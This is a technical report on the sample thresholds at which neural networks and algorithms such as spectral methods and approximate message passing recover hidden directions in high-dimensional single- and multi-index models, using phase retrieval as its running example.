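# Why neural networks miss the optimal threshold in high-dimensional estimation, and how to close the gap

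## The estimation problem and its thresholds

High-dimensional estimation means recovering an unknown vector with very many coordinates from a comparable number of observations. In many such problems, every estimate is about as good as a random guess until the number of observations per coordinate passes a threshold. The estimate then starts to resemble the true vector, and the change is more abrupt in higher dimensions. The threshold depends on the method as well as the problem, and a neural network with ordinary training often needs more data than the best known efficient algorithm.

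The standard test problem has a single hidden direction. Fix an unknown vector θ of length one in d dimensions. Each of n samples pairs an input x, whose d coordinates are independent standard Gaussian variables, with a label y that depends on x only through the projection z = θ·x:

y = h(z, ε)

Here h is the link function and ε is optional noise. Statisticians call this a single-index model, or a multi-index model when the label depends on a few such projections. The inputs alone are useless for finding θ, because a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every side; all the information lies in how the labels vary with the inputs. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace the model through a long statistical literature and explain its newer use. It is a simple setting in which to ask whether a learning method finds low-dimensional structure by itself, which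 machine-learning researchers call feature learning. (Some papers give the inputs variance 1/d and θ length √d. The projection z is the same either way.)

A brute-force search gives a first idea of how many samples the task takes. It computes the likelihood of the data under each direction in a fine net over the sphere and keeps the direction with the highest likelihood. Bruna and Hsu put the requirement at order d/η² samples for an error of η, so a fixed number of samples per dimension is enough for a fixed error. But the net has exponentially many points in d, so the search is infeasible when d is large. The remaining question is how small the sample ratio δ = n/d can be for a feasible method, where δ stays fixed as n and d grow.

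### Noiseless phase retrieval

The running example is phase retrieval, y = z². The name comes from optics and X-ray crystallography, where detectors record a wave's intensity but not its phase. For real numbers, the missing phase is just a sign. The vectors θ and −θ produce identical labels, so a method can recover θ only up to sign.

That ambiguity is harmless, but the symmetry behind it makes the simplest estimator fail. This estimator is the average of the inputs, each weighted by its label. Given a label y, the projection is +√y or −√y with equal probability, so its average is zero. The estimator's expected value is therefore also zero, and replacing the label with any function of the label does not help. For the linear link y = z, by contrast, the same estimator points towards θ and has some correlation with it at every positive δ.

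In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) call a hidden direction hard if its projection has mean zero given the label and the other hidden projections. The term does not mean computationally intractable. In phase retrieval, the only hidden direction is hard. Easy and hard directions can also occur together. For example, if swapping the hidden projections z₁ and z₂ does not change how the label depends on them, their sum is generally easy and their difference is hard.

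Without prior knowledge, an iterative method starts at random. A random unit vector has a correlation with θ of order 1/√d. This is because, for any set of d perpendicular axes that includes θ, the squares of the vector's correlations with the axes add up to one, so a typical square is 1/d. At d = 10,000, the starting correlation is about 0.01. Bruna and Hsu report that the field calls this region the "mediocrity zone".

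For y = z², a random starting guess is far from θ and also has very little slope to follow. If m is the correlation between the current guess and θ, then the fit between guess and labels, averaged over infinitely many samples, improves in proportion to m², so its slope is proportional to m. The slope is zero at m = 0, because θ and −θ are equally good answers, and it is only of order 1/√d at a random start. With finite data, a method that follows the slope has to distinguish it from random fluctuations.

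### Recovery with unlimited and with limited computation

Weak recovery means producing an estimate whose correlation with θ, ignoring sign, stays above some positive constant as d grows. A random guess doesn't achieve this because its correlation is about 1/√d, which tends to zero. Full recovery means the correlation tends to one.

The information-theoretic threshold δ_IT is the sample ratio below which no method achieves weak recovery, whatever its running time. Mondelli and Montanari (2017) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval* that, for phase retrieval with real numbers, δ_IT is 1/2 in the limit of vanishing noise. Just over half as many equations as unknowns can be enough because weak recovery requires only an estimate correlated with the true signal. Full recovery needs δ above 1, according to Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) in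 *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*.

The algorithmic threshold δ_alg is the sample ratio above which a known algorithm achieves weak recovery in time polynomial in d, and below which no such algorithm is believed to exist. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes δ_IT and δ_alg as answers to the statistical and computational versions of one question. Most of what is known about δ_alg comes from two families of algorithms.

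A spectral method builds a d × d matrix from the data,

D = (1/n) Σᵢ T(yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and returns an eigenvector from one end of its spectrum, usually the one with the largest eigenvalue. The preprocessing function T sets the weight of each sample according to its label. The expected value of D is E[T(y)] times the identity plus E[T(y)(z² − 1)] times θθᵀ. So θ is an eigenvector of the expected matrix, and as long as the second coefficient is not zero, its eigenvalue differs from all the others. The sign problem has gone, because only z² enters.

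At a fixed sample ratio, however, D does not converge to its expected value. Random fluctuations spread its eigenvalues over an interval, known as the bulk. When δ is small, the eigenvalue associated with θ is lost in the bulk, and the leading eigenvector is noise. Above a critical δ, one eigenvalue separates from the bulk and its eigenvector correlates with θ. This is the outlier transition, also called the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who found it in a related random matrix model. *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (Defilippis, Dandi et al., 2025) establishes a similar transition for several hidden directions. The critical δ depends on the choice of T, and Mondelli and Montanari derived the T that minimizes it. For noiseless phase retrieval, the minimum is δ = 1/2.

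Approximate message passing (AMP) reaches the same value by iteration. Each round multiplies the current estimate of θ by the data matrix, which gives a guess of every sample's projection. A scalar function then combines each guess with the corresponding label, and multiplying the result by the transposed matrix gives a new estimate of θ. After each multiplication, AMP also subtracts a multiple of an earlier vector, called the Onsager correction. This cancels the errors that feed back from earlier rounds because every round reuses the same data. The corrected estimate behaves like a multiple of θ plus Gaussian noise.

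Because of this, the overlap with θ is enough to describe AMP's progress in each round, and a recursion called state evolution gives each overlap from the previous one. In phase retrieval, symmetry makes zero overlap a fixed point of the recursion. Near zero, each round multiplies the overlap by about √(2δ), which exceeds one exactly when δ is above 1/2.

An overlap of exactly zero would never grow, so earlier work modified AMP or its starting point. Barbier and colleagues broke the symmetry by slightly altering the link function inside the algorithm, while others started from a spectral estimate. Chen, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, proved that AMP succeeds from a random start without either change. In the first rounds the random fluctuation is as large as the overlap, but multiplying by √(2δ) amplifies both, and AMP achieves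 weak recovery within a number of rounds proportional to log n. AMP needs extra rounds from a random start but no extra samples, so random initialization cannot be the whole explanation when a neural network needs δ above 1/2.

Between δ = 1/2 and about 1.13, AMP converges to an estimate that is only partially correlated with θ, with the correlation rising to about 0.92 at the upper end. Chen and colleagues showed that above 1.13, AMP reaches any accuracy fixed in advance. This threshold agrees with the value of 1.128 that Barbier and colleagues had computed. When δ is between 1 and 1.128, the data determine θ but AMP does not find it, which Barbier and colleagues call a hard phase.

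The definition of δ_alg includes the words "is believed to" because the evidence that no efficient algorithm works below δ_alg generally covers only restricted classes of algorithm. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (2024) relies on a 2020 theorem of Celentano and colleagues that no first-order method beats the best version of AMP after the same fixed number of iterations. First-order methods alternate multiplications by the data matrix with simple functions of the result, and they include gradient descent on a network's first layer. The paper conjectures that AMP's thresholds limit all such methods in multi-index models too. Weak recovery in noiseless phase retrieval requires no conjecture, since δ_IT and δ_alg are both 1/2 and no algorithm, efficient or not, can achieve it below that value.

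### The threshold of a network

A two-layer network computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Each of the network's m neurons projects the input onto a weight vector wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The output is a weighted average of the results. The network can learn θ only if at least one weight vector turns towards it. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the output is from the label, and the average loss over the samples is the empirical risk. Gradient descent computes the slope of the risk with respect to the weights, takes a small step downhill, and repeats.

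The network threshold δ_NN is the sample ratio above which a given network, loss and training procedure achieve weak recovery. Unlike δ_IT and δ_alg, which depend only on the estimation problem, δ_NN also depends on the activation, loss, width, step size and starting point, so anyone who quotes a value has to specify them.

In phase retrieval the slope towards θ is nearly zero at the start, so early progress depends on the curvature of the risk. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the risk, describes this curvature in every direction. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue is a direction in which the risk bends downwards. A small displacement along it grows by a constant factor at each step of gradient descent, so a correlation of 1/√d can become sizeable in a number of steps proportional to log d. Montanari and Wang proved that after any constant number of steps, the weights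 still have vanishing correlation with every hard direction.

For one neuron, the Hessian has the form (1/n) Σᵢ g(yᵢ, w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ, the same form as the matrix used in a spectral method. Here the weights g are determined by the loss, the activation and the current point in training, rather than chosen to suit the problem. According to Montanari and Wang, the network falls short because gradient descent ends up running a spectral method with poor preprocessing, whose outlier transition occurs at a larger sample size than it would with optimal preprocessing.

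The main example is a single neuron trained by gradient descent on noiseless phase retrieval. Its activation is GeLU, a smooth version of the ramp that is zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones. It is trained with the Huber loss, which grows like the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. The experiments used random starts in dimensions d between 1,000 and 4,000, with 60 runs per setting. A run counted as a success when the correlation reached 1/2. The success rate climbed from near zero to near one around δ = 6, where δ is the number of samples divided by d. A calculation based on the Hessian had placed the threshold there. The best algorithm needs only δ = 1/2, so at d = 4,000 it needs 2,000 samples, while gradient descent needs about 24,000.

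The factor of twelve somewhat overstates the loss because it compares the neuron's result with the bare minimum of correlation. Above its threshold, the neuron reaches a final correlation close to one. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026), a study of where gradient descent gets trapped in phase retrieval, reports similar behavior in simulations with d = 512, which gave full recovery whenever they gave any. Compared with the 1.13 at which AMP achieves full recovery, the neuron needs a little over five times as many samples, which is still a large gap.

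### Whose gap it is

The gap between δ_IT and δ_NN has two parts. The part between δ_IT and δ_alg limits every known efficient algorithm, so redesigning the network won't close it unless the redesign amounts to a new algorithmic discovery. The part between δ_alg and δ_NN is specific to the network. A better method already exists, and the task is to find which choice in the network or its training keeps it from doing as well. For weak recovery in phase retrieval, the whole gap from 1/2 to 6 is of this second, repairable kind, which is the main reason this report uses that problem as its running example.

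For other link functions, the part of the gap that affects all efficient algorithms can be very large. Mondelli and Montanari constructed a label distribution for which z² has the same average whatever the label. The matrix D then contains no information about θ for any T, so the spectral threshold is infinite although δ_IT is finite. As Montanari and Wang point out, such cases require the link function to meet this condition exactly, so δ_alg is usually finite.

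Both parts appear in an experiment by Barbier and colleagues on the "symmetric door", where the label is +1 if |z| exceeds a constant and −1 otherwise, and the hidden vector has entries ±1. When the constant is set so that both labels are equally common, perfect prediction is possible in principle from δ = 1, and AMP achieves it from about δ = 1.566. A network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, and even that took considerably more data and many more iterations than AMP. A single off-the-shelf network is weak evidence of what careful training could do, but the result does indicate that the shortfall is not limited to single neurons or to y = z².

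### Constant factors and powers of the dimension

The gap between a network and the best algorithm can be a constant factor, or it can grow with the dimension d. In phase retrieval, the neuron needs about 6d samples and the best algorithm needs d/2, so the gap is a factor of about twelve however large d becomes. In other problems, the network needs a higher power of d than the best algorithm does. No fixed ratio of samples to dimension is then enough for the network, so δ_NN is infinite.

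Hermite polynomials show which case applies. There is one of each degree, beginning 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, and any two are uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian variable. Every reasonable link function is a weighted sum of them. If a guess has correlation m with θ, the degree-k part of the link function contributes to the fit in proportion to mᵏ. At a random start m is about 1/√d, so this contribution is of order d^(−k/2) and shrinks by a factor of √d with each additional degree.

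The lowest positive degree, called the information exponent q, therefore controls the difficulty, at least for methods that use the raw labels. The exponent is 1 for y = z, 2 for y = z² and 3 for y = z³ − 3z. According to the results that Bruna and Hsu collect, when q is 3 or more, gradient descent that uses each sample once needs about d^(q−1) samples, and the best methods that rely only on correlations with the raw label need about d^(q/2).

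A function of the label can have a lower exponent than the label itself. For example, if y = z³ − 3z, a label above 2 can arise only from a projection above 2, so the plain average of the inputs whose labels exceed 2 points towards θ. Keeping only those samples lowers the exponent from 3 to 1. The smallest exponent that any function of the label can achieve is the generative exponent s. For this link function at d = 10,000, ignoring constants, gradient descent that uses each sample once needs 100 million samples, the best correlation method needs a million, and the average over large labels needs ten thousand.

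For y = z², both exponents are 2. No function of the label lowers them to 1, because squaring removes the sign of z, but the best algorithms still need only a number of samples proportional to d. When s exceeds 2, every known efficient method needs a number of samples that grows as a higher power of d. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) puts this number at order d^(s/2) and gives evidence that no efficient method can do better, although brute-force search needs only order d. A network that needs d^(s/2) samples on such a problem therefore does about as well as any known efficient method.

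## Computing the best threshold an efficient algorithm can reach

When the best algorithms need a number of samples proportional to d, it takes only a short calculation to find the constant δ_alg. For a single hidden direction, start with E[z | y], the mean projection given the label. If it differs from zero for a non-negligible share of labels, a weighted average of the inputs correlates with θ at every positive δ, and δ_alg is 0. If it is zero for every label, as in phase retrieval, compute m(y) = E[z² | y]. Then

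δ_alg = 1 / E[(m(y) − 1)²].

Without conditioning on the label, z² has mean 1, so m(y) − 1 is how much the label y changes the expected squared projection. Labels that change it a lot make θ easier to find. If no label changes it, the formula gives infinity, and the number of samples required grows faster than d.

Mondelli and Montanari derived this expression as the lowest threshold of any spectral method. Barbier and colleagues derived the same expression by analyzing AMP, where it is the sample ratio at which zero overlap stops being stable. Researchers conjecture that no other efficient algorithm does better, but this is known only where δ_alg equals δ_IT.

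### When an eigenvalue leaves the bulk

The derivation starts with a spectral method whose preprocessing function T is fixed. In *Phase Transitions of Spectral Initialization for High-Dimensional Nonconvex Estimation*, Lu and Li (2017) determined exactly when the method's leading eigenvector correlates with the signal, provided T is bounded and nonnegative. Mondelli and Montanari extended the result to functions that take both positive and negative values.

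In coordinates where θ is the first axis, the label of each sample depends only on the first coordinate of the input, and the other d − 1 coordinates are independent of the label. The matrix D then splits into a corner entry, a large block of noise with weights T(yᵢ), and a row and column that connect the two. Random matrix theory gives the largest eigenvalue of the noise block, and the corner and connecting row determine whether D has an eigenvalue larger than that.

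Two functions of an auxiliary variable λ, which has to exceed every value of T, settle the matter:

ψ(λ) = λ (1/δ + E[T/(λ − T)])

φ(λ) = λ E[z² T/(λ − T)]

The minimum of ψ is the upper edge of the bulk, and an eigenvalue separates when φ is larger than ψ at the minimizing λ. Write r = T(y)/(λ − T(y)). Setting the derivative of ψ to zero gives E[r²] = 1/δ, and the inequality φ > ψ becomes E[(z² − 1) r] > 1/δ. So at the transition

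E[(z² − 1) r] = E[r²] = 1/δ.

Solving the first equality for λ and then reading off δ gives the threshold of a given T. Lu and Li constructed a case with more than one solution, in which the eigenvector becomes correlated with the signal, loses that correlation and regains it as δ grows, so it is worth looking for all the roots.

The equations are easy to solve when T is 1 for some labels and 0 for the rest. If p is the fraction of samples with weight 1, and g is the mean of T(y)(z² − 1), the threshold is p/g² as long as g is positive. For phase retrieval, one natural choice is to keep only the samples with large labels. Lu and Li simulated this with a cut-off of y > 1.5, for which the formula gives a threshold of 1.04. The best cut-off, near 2.7, lowers the threshold to 0.87, which is still well above 1/2. The theory describes the limit of infinite d, but Lu and Li's simulated correlations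 matched it closely at d = 4,096.

T must be bounded because otherwise a single sample can determine the leading eigenvector of D. Suppose T(y) = y in phase retrieval. The largest of n labels is about 2 log n, and that sample contributes an eigenvalue of about (2 log n)/δ to D. As n grows, this eigenvalue exceeds the rest of the spectrum, and the leading eigenvector points towards that sample's input. Early guarantees for this choice of T therefore needed somewhat more than order d samples. Discarding the largest labels reduced the requirement to order d.

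### The best preprocessing function

Since r depends only on the label, z² can be replaced by its conditional mean m(y) in the first expectation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

1/δ = E[(m(y) − 1) r] ≤ √E[(m(y) − 1)²] · √E[r²] = √E[(m(y) − 1)²] / √δ.

Multiplying both sides by √δ and squaring leaves

1/δ ≤ E[(m(y) − 1)²],

so no preprocessing function has a threshold below the value of δ_alg given above. The two sides are equal only if r is proportional to m(y) − 1, and the transition equations then force the constant of proportionality to be 1. Solving r = T/(λ − T) for T, and dropping an overall factor that has no effect on the eigenvectors, gives

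T*(y) = 1 − 1/m(y).

This function is positive for labels that indicate a large projection and negative for those that indicate a small one. It is very negative when m(y) is close to zero, because such a label means θ is almost perpendicular to the input. Earlier methods used only non-negative weights and relied on the large labels. Mondelli and Montanari's proof implies that, for phase retrieval, every non-negative T leaves a gap to the ideal threshold.

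The quantity E[(m(y) − 1)²] is the variance of a conditional mean of z², so by the law of total variance it cannot exceed the variance of z², which is 2. When the hidden direction is hard, δ_alg is therefore at least 1/2. Noiseless phase retrieval attains this bound, so no other problem with one hard direction has a lower threshold.

A function with the lowest threshold need not give the most accurate estimate once δ is above it. Luo, Alghamdi and Lu (2018), in *Optimal Spectral Initialization for Signal Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, solved this second problem. If m(y) stays above some positive constant, the same T* gives the highest correlation at every δ above the threshold, so there is nothing to retune as the data set grows. The squared correlation is 1/(1 + β), where β solves

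E[(m(y) − 1)² / (1 + m(y)/β)] = 1/δ.

If m(y) can come arbitrarily close to zero, T* is unbounded and the theory does not cover it. No bounded function then attains the optimum, but Luo and colleagues constructed bounded functions that come as close to it as desired.

### Two worked examples

For y = z², the label determines z² exactly, so m(y) = y. The mean of (z² − 1)² is 2, and δ_alg = 1/2. The optimal function is T*(y) = 1 − 1/y, which tends to minus infinity as y approaches zero. Mondelli and Montanari avoid this by shrinking r by the factor 1/√(2δ), which turns the function into

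T(y) = (y − 1) / (y + √(2δ) − 1).

This function is bounded and still achieves weak recovery for every δ above 1/2. Its values range from −1 to 1 at δ = 2 and from about −10.5 to 1 at δ = 0.6, which means that near the threshold the method depends heavily on samples with very small labels. The complex version also did well outside the Gaussian model. When Mondelli and Montanari reconstructed a photograph of a Botticelli painting from simulated diffraction patterns, it gave a good estimate at δ = 4, while the older method of discarding large labels needed δ = 12 to do about as well.

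The second example is a label that says only whether |z| exceeds its median, about 0.6745. A Gaussian integral gives m = 1.857 for the upper half and m = 0.143 for the lower half. Both differ from 1 by 0.857, so

δ_alg = 1/0.857² ≈ 1.36.

The optimal weights are 0.46 for samples in the upper half and −6.0 for those in the lower half. With weights of 1 and 0 instead, the formula p/g² gives 2.72, exactly twice the optimum. The zero weight discards the lower half of the inputs, which are informative because θ is nearly perpendicular to many of them.

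For a link function without a closed form, we can estimate m(y) by simulation, since the calculation involves only the scalar z and the label. The procedure is to draw many pairs (z, y), sort them by label, and average z² within narrow bins. Each bin needs many samples, because sampling noise in the bin averages inflates the estimate of E[(m(y) − 1)²] and makes δ_alg look too low.

### From weak to full recovery

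Weak recovery is a modest goal, and a spectral method does not get much further at a fixed sample ratio δ, because its correlation with θ tends to one only as δ tends to infinity. AMP can reach full recovery at a finite δ, which we can compute from its state evolution.

Let q be the squared correlation between AMP's current estimate and θ. The projection of a sample splits into a part u that the estimate predicts and an independent part w that it does not:

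z = √q u + √(1 − q) w

Both u and w are standard Gaussian variables. The label reveals something about w, and the function

h(q) = E[(E[w | y, u])²] / (1 − q)

measures how much. In Mondelli and Montanari's form of the recursion, one round of AMP turns q into

q_new = δ h(q) / (1 + δ h(q)).

When q is small, E[w | y, u] is approximately √q u (m(y) − 1), so h(q) is approximately q E[(m(y) − 1)²]. Each round then multiplies q by δ E[(m(y) − 1)²], which exceeds one exactly when δ is above δ_alg. Mondelli and Montanari proved that when δ is below δ_alg, AMP loses a small correlation even if it is given one at the start.

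AMP stops improving when q_new = q, which happens at the sample ratio

δ(q) = q / ((1 − q) h(q)).

For y = z², the label and u leave only the sign of z uncertain, and the conditional mean of z is √y tanh(u√(qy)/(1 − q)). Numerical integration then gives the whole curve:

| Correlation with θ, √q | Sample ratio δ(q) |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.71 | 1.01 |
| 0.92 | 1.128 |
| 0.97 | 1.10 |
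| near 1 | 1.00 |

The correlation rises as long as the available δ is larger than the value on the curve. From an uninformative start at δ = 0.83, AMP's correlation rises to 0.50 and stops there. When δ is above 1.128, the highest point of the curve, AMP reaches full recovery. In the hard phase, where δ is between 1 and 1.128, it stops on the rising part of the curve, but it would reach full recovery if it started close enough to θ to be past the peak.

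The table also allows a fairer comparison for the single GeLU neuron. AMP reaches a correlation of 1/2, the experiment's criterion for success, at δ = 0.83, so the neuron needs about seven times as many samples as AMP, rather than twelve. The best spectral estimate reaches the same correlation at about δ = 1.04, according to the formula of Luo and colleagues. The spectral method and AMP share a weak-recovery threshold, but AMP is more accurate above it.

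For other link functions, the curve still starts at δ_alg, but its right end can differ. With the median label, the curve rises without limit because one bit per sample cannot exactly determine a vector of arbitrary real numbers. Full recovery becomes possible if the entries of the hidden vector are known to be ±1, as in the "symmetric door" experiment of Barbier and colleagues. AMP then does no better than chance until 1.36 and does not fully recover the vector until 1.566.

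Such prior knowledge changes the full-recovery thresholds but not AMP's weak-recovery threshold, provided the entries have mean zero and the same variance. An information-theoretic threshold for full recovery can therefore lie below an algorithmic threshold for weak recovery, and one is a poor guide to the other. For example, if only a tenth of the entries are nonzero, noiseless phase retrieval is solvable in principle from δ = 0.1, but AMP does no better than guessing below δ = 0.5.

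### Real and complex signals

Published thresholds for phase retrieval differ by a factor of about two depending on whether the signal is real or complex, and papers often state the convention only once. Optics papers use complex numbers, while most neural network papers use real ones. In *Phase retrieval in high dimensions*, Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues collected the thresholds for several kinds of input, all for noiseless labels and Gaussian signals.

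| Signal and inputs | Weak recovery, AMP | Full recovery, in principle | Full recovery, AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, Gaussian inputs | 0.5 | 1 | 1.128 |
| Complex, Gaussian inputs | 1 | 2 | 2.027 |
| Real, orthogonal columns | 1.5 | 1 | 1.584 |
| Complex, unitary columns | 2 | 2 | 2.265 |

(Maillard and colleagues print 1.12 for the entry 1.128, and other papers round it to 1.13.)

For weak recovery with Gaussian inputs, the factor of two between the real and complex thresholds follows from the formula for δ_alg, because the squared modulus of a standard complex Gaussian variable has variance 1, while the square of a real one has variance 2. Comparing a real-valued network with the complex threshold would make its shortfall look like a factor of six instead of twelve.

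Halving a complex threshold gives the correct real threshold only in special cases. Suppose a detector counts photons, so that y is a Poisson variable with mean κ times the squared projection, where κ is the brightness. Luo and colleagues found a threshold of 1 + 1/κ for complex signals. The same calculation for real signals uses m(y) = (2y + 1)/(2κ + 1) and gives 1/2 + 1/(4κ). At κ = 5, the complex threshold is 1.2 and the real one is 0.55, so halving the complex threshold gives 0.6, which is too high. AMP's full-recovery threshold for complex signals, 2.027, is also less than twice the real one, 1.128.

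The last two rows of the table are for data matrices whose columns are exactly perpendicular and of equal length. For real-valued signals, this structure raises the weak-recovery threshold from 0.5 to 1.5. A threshold computed for independent Gaussian inputs may therefore be far off for structured ones, even if each input looks Gaussian on its own.

### Several hidden directions

With k hidden projections z = (z₁, …, z_k), the conditional second moment becomes a k × k matrix. Suppose first that E[z | y] is zero for every label, and define

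M(y) = E[zzᵀ | y] − I.

AMP's overlap is now also a matrix, Q, and the small-overlap approximation still applies. One round replaces Q with δ E[M(y) Q M(y)]. The overlap grows if δ times the largest eigenvalue of the linear map Q → E[M(y) Q M(y)] exceeds one, so δ_alg is the reciprocal of that eigenvalue. We can compute the eigenvalue by applying the map repeatedly, starting from the identity matrix, and recording the factor by which the result grows each time. When k = 1, this gives the earlier formula.

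The calculation is simplest when the matrices M(y) have the same eigenvectors for all labels. Each eigenvector then defines a single-direction problem, and δ_alg is the smallest of these problems' thresholds. For y = z₁z₂, the shared eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two directions. A large positive label indicates a large sum, and a large negative label indicates a large difference. Numerical integration gives a threshold of about 0.59 for both. For y = z₁² + z₂², every direction in the hidden plane has a threshold of 1. For the sign of z₁z₂z₃, a version of the parity problem, M(y) is zero for both labels and δ_alg is infinite.

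If E[z | y] is not always zero, some directions can be learned at any positive δ, and learning them can make others easier to learn. Take y = z₁ + z₁z₂. The label has no linear relationship with z₂, but once z₁ is known, the remaining term, z₁z₂, is proportional to z₂. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* describes a hierarchy of this kind, called the grand staircase. To find the threshold of a later direction, the stability calculation has to start from the overlap AMP has already reached. Treating the earlier directions as perfectly known would generally give too low a threshold, because at finite δ AMP has usually learned them only in part.

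The same hierarchy appears in attention networks, the main component of language models. In *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied attention layers with low-rank weight matrices. The output of such a network depends on the input sequence only through a few projections of each element, so the AMP analysis applies with modest changes. They found that in a two-layer network, the weights of each layer have a different weak-recovery threshold.

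How much of this is proved depends on the algorithm. The original proof of the AMP threshold for several directions relied on side information, a noisy hint about the hidden directions that can be arbitrarily weak but must be present. *Fundamental computational limits* shows that, with such a hint, AMP succeeds above the threshold in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the hint's inverse strength. The claim that AMP also succeeds from a random start, in about log d rounds, rested on a heuristic argument and simulations. Chen and colleagues later proved that AMP needs no hint, but only for phase retrieval.

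Spectral methods need no hint, but for several directions it took longer to show that they reach the same threshold. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, recount the steps. Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli analyzed the ordinary matrix D, with one number as the weight of each sample, and found the best weights. They showed that the resulting threshold equals AMP's when the conditional second-moment matrices share their eigenvectors. Defilippis and colleagues replaced the number by a small matrix T(y), which gives

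D = (1/n) Σᵢ T(yᵢ) ⊗ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of T(yᵢ) multiplies a full copy of xᵢxᵢᵀ. If T(y) is p × p, then D has pd rows and its leading eigenvector can be split into p candidate directions. Defilippis and colleagues proved that this method reaches AMP's threshold under the same condition on the eigenvectors and conjectured that it does so in general.

Montanari and Wang listed the general case as open in February 2026, and Krzakala and colleagues proved the conjecture in August. When the matrices T(y) do not commute, the problem no longer separates into scalar ones, so they had to locate the edge of the eigenvalue bulk for the full matrix and show that noise produces no eigenvalues beyond it. They also showed that no bounded T(y) of any fixed size has a lower threshold. A spectral method therefore achieves weak recovery above AMP's threshold for any fixed number of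 hidden directions, without side information.

Weak recovery here means a nonvanishing overlap with the hidden subspace, so recovering a single direction is enough. The theorem therefore establishes when the first direction becomes learnable. The thresholds for later directions in the staircase come from the analysis of AMP with side information.

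## Computing how the sample requirement grows with dimension

When a network falls short by a power of d, or when δ_alg is infinite, it is useful to know what power of d each method's sample requirement grows as. For the standard methods, this power depends on the information exponent q and the generative exponent s, which we can compute from the link function alone before training.

### The information exponent

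Write He_k for the Hermite polynomial of degree k and compute

c_k = E[y He_k(z)], for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The information exponent q is the smallest k for which c_k is not zero. Noise that averages to zero at every z does not change it. The exponent is 1 for the ramp max(0, z) and the sigmoid, and 2 for |z|.

A small change to a link function can substantially change its exponent. The function z³ = He₃(z) + 3z has exponent 1, but subtracting 3z leaves He₃(z), which has exponent 3. A less obvious example is y = z² exp(−z²). Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(−z²) gives, up to a constant, a Gaussian density with variance 1/3. Under that density, z⁴ and z² both have mean 1/3, so c₂, which is proportional to the mean of z⁴ − z², is zero. The odd coefficients vanish by symmetry, but c₄ is nonzero, so q = 4.

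### The cost of using each sample once

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each sample or small batch. In one-pass training every update uses fresh data, so with one sample per update the number of updates equals the number of samples. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) gives a short derivation of how many samples one-pass SGD needs. The derivation assumes the correlation loss 1 − y f(x) and a single neuron whose activation is the link function and whose weight vector w has length one.

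Let m be the correlation between w and θ. The mean of He_j(w·x) He_k(θ·x) is zero when j and k differ, and k! mᵏ when they are equal. The average loss is therefore a constant minus the sum of c_k² mᵏ/k!. For small m the lowest power dominates, so the slope towards θ is of order m^(q−1). The gradient from a single sample contains noise of order 1 in each of its d coordinates, so its squared length is of order d.

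A step of size η adds about η m^(q−1) to the correlation. The noise lengthens w in other directions, and rescaling w to length one then reduces the correlation by about η² d m/2. The best compromise is η = m^(q−2)/d, for which the expected gain per sample is about

m^(2q−3) / (2d).

Adding up the gains from a starting correlation of m = 1/√d gives the number of samples needed to reach a sizeable correlation. This number is of order d when q = 1, d log d when q = 2, and d^(q−1) when q is 3 or more. For q = 3 the sum is about d², and doubling the initial correlation takes three quarters of those samples. At d = 10,000, going from 0.01 to 0.02 takes about 75 million samples.

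Taking a single gradient step on a large batch does not reduce the sample requirement. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* that averaging n gradients at a random starting point gives a vector whose squared correlation with θ is about n/d^q. A random vector already has a squared correlation of 1/d, so the step gives no improvement until n exceeds d^(q−1).

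*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent in this setting and proved the three rates, with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms. It also showed that once the correlation is sizeable, the rest of training needs only order d samples, whatever q is. In the paper's simulations at d = 3,000, runs on z³ − 3z used 90 million samples, or ten times d², and stayed near zero correlation for nearly all of them. The same method converged quickly in runs of 1.5 million samples when it started from a correlation of 1/2.

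Their lower bound for q of 3 or more assumes steps of order d^(−q/2) at most. Without that restriction, their argument rules out success only up to about d^(q/2) samples. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, extended the d^(q−1) bound to steps as large as about 1/√d and to weights that are not rescaled. Their theorem covers two-layer networks with ReLU (the ramp), GeLU or sigmoid activations, trained on bounded labels with the correlation loss. Each update adds a multiple of the current input to a weight vector. If these multiples were fixed numbers, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and their correlation with θ would stay near 1/√d. The multiples actually depend on the data, but Barzilai and Shamir proved that this dependence has little effect for about d^(q−1) steps.

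For phase retrieval, q = 2 and one-pass SGD needs order d log d samples. The required ratio n/d therefore grows as log d, so strictly speaking one-pass training has no finite δ_NN. The GeLU neuron with a threshold near 6 was trained differently, using every sample at every step.

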